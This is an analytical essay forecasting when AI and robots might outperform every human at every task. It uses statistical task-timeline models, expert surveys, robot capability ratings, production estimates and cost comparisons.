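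Slow experiments delay human researchers as well as AI, so they do more to limit how far AI gets ahead than to stop it from overtaking people. But people also run the laboratories and treat the patients, and even a million copies of an AI that can't do physical work would still need people for those jobs.

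## From almost every task to every task, including physical work

An AI could be better than the best living mathematician, lawyer and novelist and still be unable to change a nappy or rewire a house. To reach the all-humans stage, AI must outperform every human at these physical jobs and at the last few cognitive tasks it hasn't mastered. Those cognitive tasks alone could take years to master.

### Why the last tasks can take so long

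Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and the dates when AI overtakes people at them follow a bell curve centred on 2027, with a standard deviation of three years. (These numbers are invented.) AI is then ahead on 90% of tasks by about 2031 and on 99% by 2034, and it passes people on the last task around 2037. The last task needn't involve any special obstacle, because among 1,000 tasks, at least one is likely to come very late.

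A longer list is likely to include more extreme outliers. With 10,000 tasks on the same curve, AI can't do the last one until 2038 or 2039. AI also takes longer to be able to do whole jobs than single tasks. If a job consists of 20 tasks picked at random from the list, AI has an even chance of being able to do all 20 only by the middle of 2032, more than five years after it can do the average task.

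AI that speeds up research would shorten the time between AI outperforming humans at almost every task and at every task. The next table is based on the assumptions that the faster pace starts in 2031, when AI outperforms humans on 90% of tasks, and that the original dates don't already account for it.

| | No speed-up | Twice the pace | Five times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of tasks | 2034 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2031 |
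| Last task | 2037 | Late 2033 | Early 2032 |

But building machines and testing them on real objects also takes time. If that work takes up half of the wait after 2031 and AI can't shorten it, then AI still wouldn't outperform humans at the last task until 2034, even if research went five times faster.

There is also a strong financial incentive to automate the last 1% of a task. Firstpost's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI may outperform humans* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that as AI goes from 95% to 99% of a task, the human role narrows "but becomes even more important". If AI's share takes no time, a person who does the other 5% can finish 20 times as many tasks as before, and a person who does 1% can finish 100 times as many.

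The bell curve in the example is almost certainly too narrow. Chess programs passed the highest human rating in 2006, which is 21 years, or seven standard deviations, before the middle of the curve. A bell curve that narrow would almost never include a task that early, so the real dates must be more spread out, and some tasks could come as long as 21 years after the middle.

### What researchers expected in 2018

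Few surveys ask about "almost all" and "nearly all" separately. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did, with 164 complete responses from people approached at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The survey asked when AI would be able to match or outperform a typical human at a given share of the tasks people are paid to do. It also distinguished between many narrow systems that together cover those tasks and one broadly capable system.

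| Share of paid tasks | Many narrow systems | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

Respondents thought that AI could already do about a fifth of paid tasks. Their median answers gave it a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks within 25 years of 2018, and 99% within 50 years. Fifteen people gave an answer that meant "never" to at least one question. All 15 gave it for 99% of tasks, but only six gave it for 90% with narrow systems.

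The gap is wider than a bell curve would produce. A bell curve that reaches 50% after 10 years and 90% after 25 would reach 99% after about 37 years, but the researchers said 50. A log-normal curve, on which each further step into the tail multiplies the wait instead of adding to it, fits much better. It reaches 99% after 53 years and puts the last of 1,000 tasks about a century after 2018. That is close to the date AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2023 for full automation of labor. I wouldn't make much of the match, though, because this calculation treats several group medians as one person's forecast.

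Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared AI only with the typical human and asked about at most 99% of tasks, whereas the all-humans stage requires AI to outperform every human at every task. Their respondents answered before anyone had seen what large language models could do, so the pattern of their answers is more useful now than the dates.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which refined our ability to see, move and grasp over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless even though they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it impressive because they are bad at it.

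The age of a skill is only a loose guide to how hard it is for a machine. Recognising objects is an old skill, for example, but machines now do it very well in photographs. The paradox has held up best for handling objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) find that robots are much further along with moving around than with handling objects. A robot can safely cross a room while 10 centimetres off course, but reaching for a glass takes more precision and control over how hard it squeezes. Practice in simulation also carries over to the real world better for moving around than for handling objects.

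Another part of the explanation is that robots have less data to learn from. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces on their fingertips while buttoning a shirt. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that robot datasets are far smaller than the trillions of pieces of text used for language models, and that simulations lack the complexity of the real world.

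### Robots in homes

Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks in February 2026. For each task, they counted only what the best available robot did without human control.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production | Picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; manoeuvring underwater |
| In pilots | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
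| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Every household task was still at the laboratory stage. Laundry was among the most advanced. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Another company, DYNA Robotics, used robots to fold more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. But towels are much alike, and no robot was folding a full range of ordinary clothes commercially. The closest a robot came to assembling furniture was holding planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

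Robots' biggest weakness is transfer, the ability to do a task with new objects or in a new place. For example, Physical Intelligence showed a robot unlocking a door, but the robot turned the key the right way up without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain take this as a sign that the company had trained it on that lock.

Robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's latest AI Index (reported in Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). The 95% for T-shirts is consistent with this, because companies usually demonstrate the tasks their robots are best at. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as "still early".

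The standards here are also much lower than those of the all-humans stage, which would require a robot to outperform the world's best laundry worker. Rivière and Denain allow the laundry robot ten times as long as an average person would take, and ask only for folding that an average person would find satisfactory.

### Robots in factories

Factories suit robots better, because a company can arrange them to fit the machine. A humanoid robot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg loaded 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It did only this task for 11 months. Carmakers publish almost no comparisons with human workers, so the result mainly shows that the robot is durable. In a test at a Siemens plant, a robot from the British company Humanoid worked alone for over eight hours, moved about 60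 containers an hour and completed more than 90% of its tasks, according to Banker's *Siemens и NVIDIA тестват хуманоиден робот, който работи 8 часа във фабрика* (2026).

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* compares humanoid robots with a skilled worker at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. The robots need 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, and the worker needs about 15. The robots succeed over 98% of the time, which can still mean nearly two failures an hour. Because they take about 2.5 times as long per part, a robot running 20 hours a day loads about as many parts as a person does in an eight-hour shift. Whether the robot is "better" at the job depends on whether we count parts per hour or parts per day.

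The strongest claim comes from a tablet factory in Nanchang, where four AgiBot humanoids worked an eight-hour shift doing final quality checks. 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*, which relays Chinese media, reports that each operation took 18 to 20 seconds, that over 99.9% succeeded, and that the robots' speed was fully comparable to that of people. If this is right, robots have caught up with people at one well-defined factory job, but that is little evidence of how they would do at other jobs, even on the same line.

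City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to do wiring, welding, painting or polishing in car plants for at least eight years. That may be too pessimistic about wiring, since Rivière and Denain note that the battery maker CATL says its humanoids already plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. The all-humans stage also doesn't require one humanoid to do everything, as long as some machine can do each task. Fixed robot arms, for example, have welded car frames for decades.

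### Forecasts for robots

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel uses a definition of AGI that covers only non-physical work, so its 2050 date doesn't tell us when robots will match people. LEAP also asked its panelists to choose between scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. Even in the slowest scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that this is itself a contested forecast. A panelist who expects less has no lower scenario to choose, so the answers could make the panel look more optimistic about robots than it is.

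The same critique quotes Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism, who thinks a general-purpose humanoid for household chores needs about another decade of technical progress. Robotics staff at the technology company SoftServe seem to agree. 24 Техно's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* reports that in a company poll, 44% of them expected robots to become a normal part of household life in five to ten years and 41% thought it would take longer. The staff considered a robot that could fully replace a skilled worker such as an electrician among the hardest to build.

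In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Such a robot could still do every task badly, so the forecast is less optimistic than it sounds.

Robots have long fallen short of expectations for physical work. Euro.cz's *Odpočiň si, udělá to stroj* recalls a 1966 British television programme about a domestic robot that would cook dinner, walk the dog and look after the baby. The robot's makers planned to have it working ten years later.

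### A long delay or a short one

Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, argues that the wait will be long because technologies that reshaped the world's economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. This is good evidence about when robots will transform the economy, but weaker evidence about the all-humans stage, which depends on what the best machines can do, not on how widely they are deployed.

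The same distinction weakens the argument from manufacturing, because a few hundred robots would be enough to show that the technology works. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes a professional forecaster saying that eliminating 7 million jobs takes a lot of robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They think that 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable if demand explodes at the end of 2027, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Replacing 7 million workers one for one would take over two years at 3 million robots a year, and nearly five years at 1.5 million.

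Manufacturing could still delay the capability indirectly, by limiting the data available for training. If robots learn mainly from real experience, developers would have to build many mediocre robots to train good ones. A fleet of 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record two million hours of experience daily. A laboratory with 20 robots working the same hours would need more than 13 years to record that much.

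Safety may slow the automation of physical work. In *Robotics*, Allison Okamura treats safety standards as crucial to the continued adoption of robots. Centrum.cz lists batteries, cooling and working next to people without barriers among the problems that factories haven't solved. Robots also can't learn by trial and error as freely as language models can, because a mistake while lifting a patient out of bed could injure the patient.

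Amodei argues for a short delay because he expects good enough AI to help people build better robots. There are early signs of this. The developers of the robot in the Siemens test did much of the work in a virtual environment, and Banker reports that it took them about seven months instead of up to two years. Anthropic finds that newer general-purpose models are getting better at supervising specialised robot-control models, for instance by noticing when a planned movement will fail. The strongest supervisors already help on tasks that the control model can't do alone, but on other tasks the combination still does worse than the control model by itself.

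The World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) reports that speakers at Davos in January went further, saying that the core technical work is largely complete, although robots for homes need more. This is hard to reconcile with Rivière and Denain's ratings a month later, which placed most handling tasks at the laboratory stage.

Factory expansion could be fast once there is a robot worth mass-producing. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months, regardless of cost. The tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, which would currently allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. Their estimates assume that ordinary people run the expansion. Robots that help build other robots would speed it up, but only after the first few waves of production.

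Production is growing quickly. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and claims 43.1% of the world market. That implies about 22,500 shipments worldwide in those six months, more than in all of 2025. But Denain and Rivière say most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so these sales don't show that the robots are useful. Firm industrial orders are smaller. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports that the company Humanoid plans to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots into the factories of the German supplier Schaeffler by 2032, with the first due between December 2026 and June 2027.

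Most of the disagreement is about whether AI can make up for the missing data, either with better simulations or by learning a new physical task from a few examples, as people do. If it can, a superhuman AI researcher might develop capable robots within a few years. Otherwise, the pace depends on fleets of real machines, and the long forecasts look more sensible. The weak results on transfer so far favour the slower view, but they predate any AI that could take over robotics research.

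### Better but dearer

Robots are more likely than software to outperform people but still cost more than people do, because each robot needs its own motors and joints.

A robot's cost per hour depends mostly on how many hours it works. Rivière and Denain put the price of a humanoid made by Figure at $130,000. If it lasts three years and works in a factory 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, it costs about $7 an hour before power and repairs. If it takes 2.5 times as long as a person to do the same work, an hour's worth of human work costs $18. In a home where it works one hour a day, the same robot costs $119 an hour. Robots could therefore be cheaper than factory workers but still much more expensive than a cleaner. According to Centrum.cz, nobody has publicly shown that a humanoid on a factory line has paid for itself.

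Unlike high-level machine intelligence, the all-humans stage as worded has no cost condition. A robot that performed surgery better than every surgeon but cost a million dollars per operation would count towards the all-humans stage but not towards high-level machine intelligence.

### Tasks that need a human

Some tasks by their nature require a human. The law requires jurors to be people. A machine that knew more theology than any priest still couldn't celebrate Mass, because that requires ordination, and the church decides whom it ordains. Cars have been faster than sprinters for more than a century, but they can't compete in the Olympic 100 metres.

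The AI Impacts surveys leave such tasks out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted all tasks people are paid to do, including priesthood, which may be one reason some respondents answered "never" for 99%. OpenAI's charter avoids the problem by requiring only "most" economically valuable work. The all-humans stage covers "every task" without exception, so on a literal reading AI can never reach it.

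The claim that AI will outperform all humans at every task can be true if we describe tasks by their results. An AI could weigh evidence more accurately than any juror, and a robot could run 100 metres faster than any athlete. But these descriptions leave out part of what people value. A defendant has a right to the judgement of fellow citizens, and spectators want to see what a human body can do. It seems better to exclude such tasks, as AI Impacts does, so that the forecast stays about what machines can do.

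The exception for tasks only humans can do has to stay narrow, or it would cover much of the economy. Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* describes a survey in which most Americans were comfortable with robots in grocery stockrooms, but only 39% were comfortable with them at a self-checkout area. That discomfort doesn't mean only humans can supervise a self-checkout, and it may fade as people get used to the robots.

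It helps to ask whether customers would still prefer the human if they couldn't tell the difference. A listener who prefers a human pianist, but can't tell which pianist is human when both play behind a screen, cares about who is playing rather than how well. Nursing may be a harder case. If patients recover better with a human nurse than with a robot that makes no mistakes, perhaps because they find the human comforting, it is much harder to say whether the robot is worse at nursing or just isn't human.

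Radiology shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether AI has overtaken humans at a whole job. According to Firstpost, Amodei says AI has become better than radiologists at reading scans, yet there are no fewer radiologists, because "somehow there's still demand for the underlying human skill". Patients may want to hear bad news from a person, or hospitals may want somebody to take responsibility. But radiologists may also still do parts of the job better than AI, in which case AI hasn't fully overtaken them.
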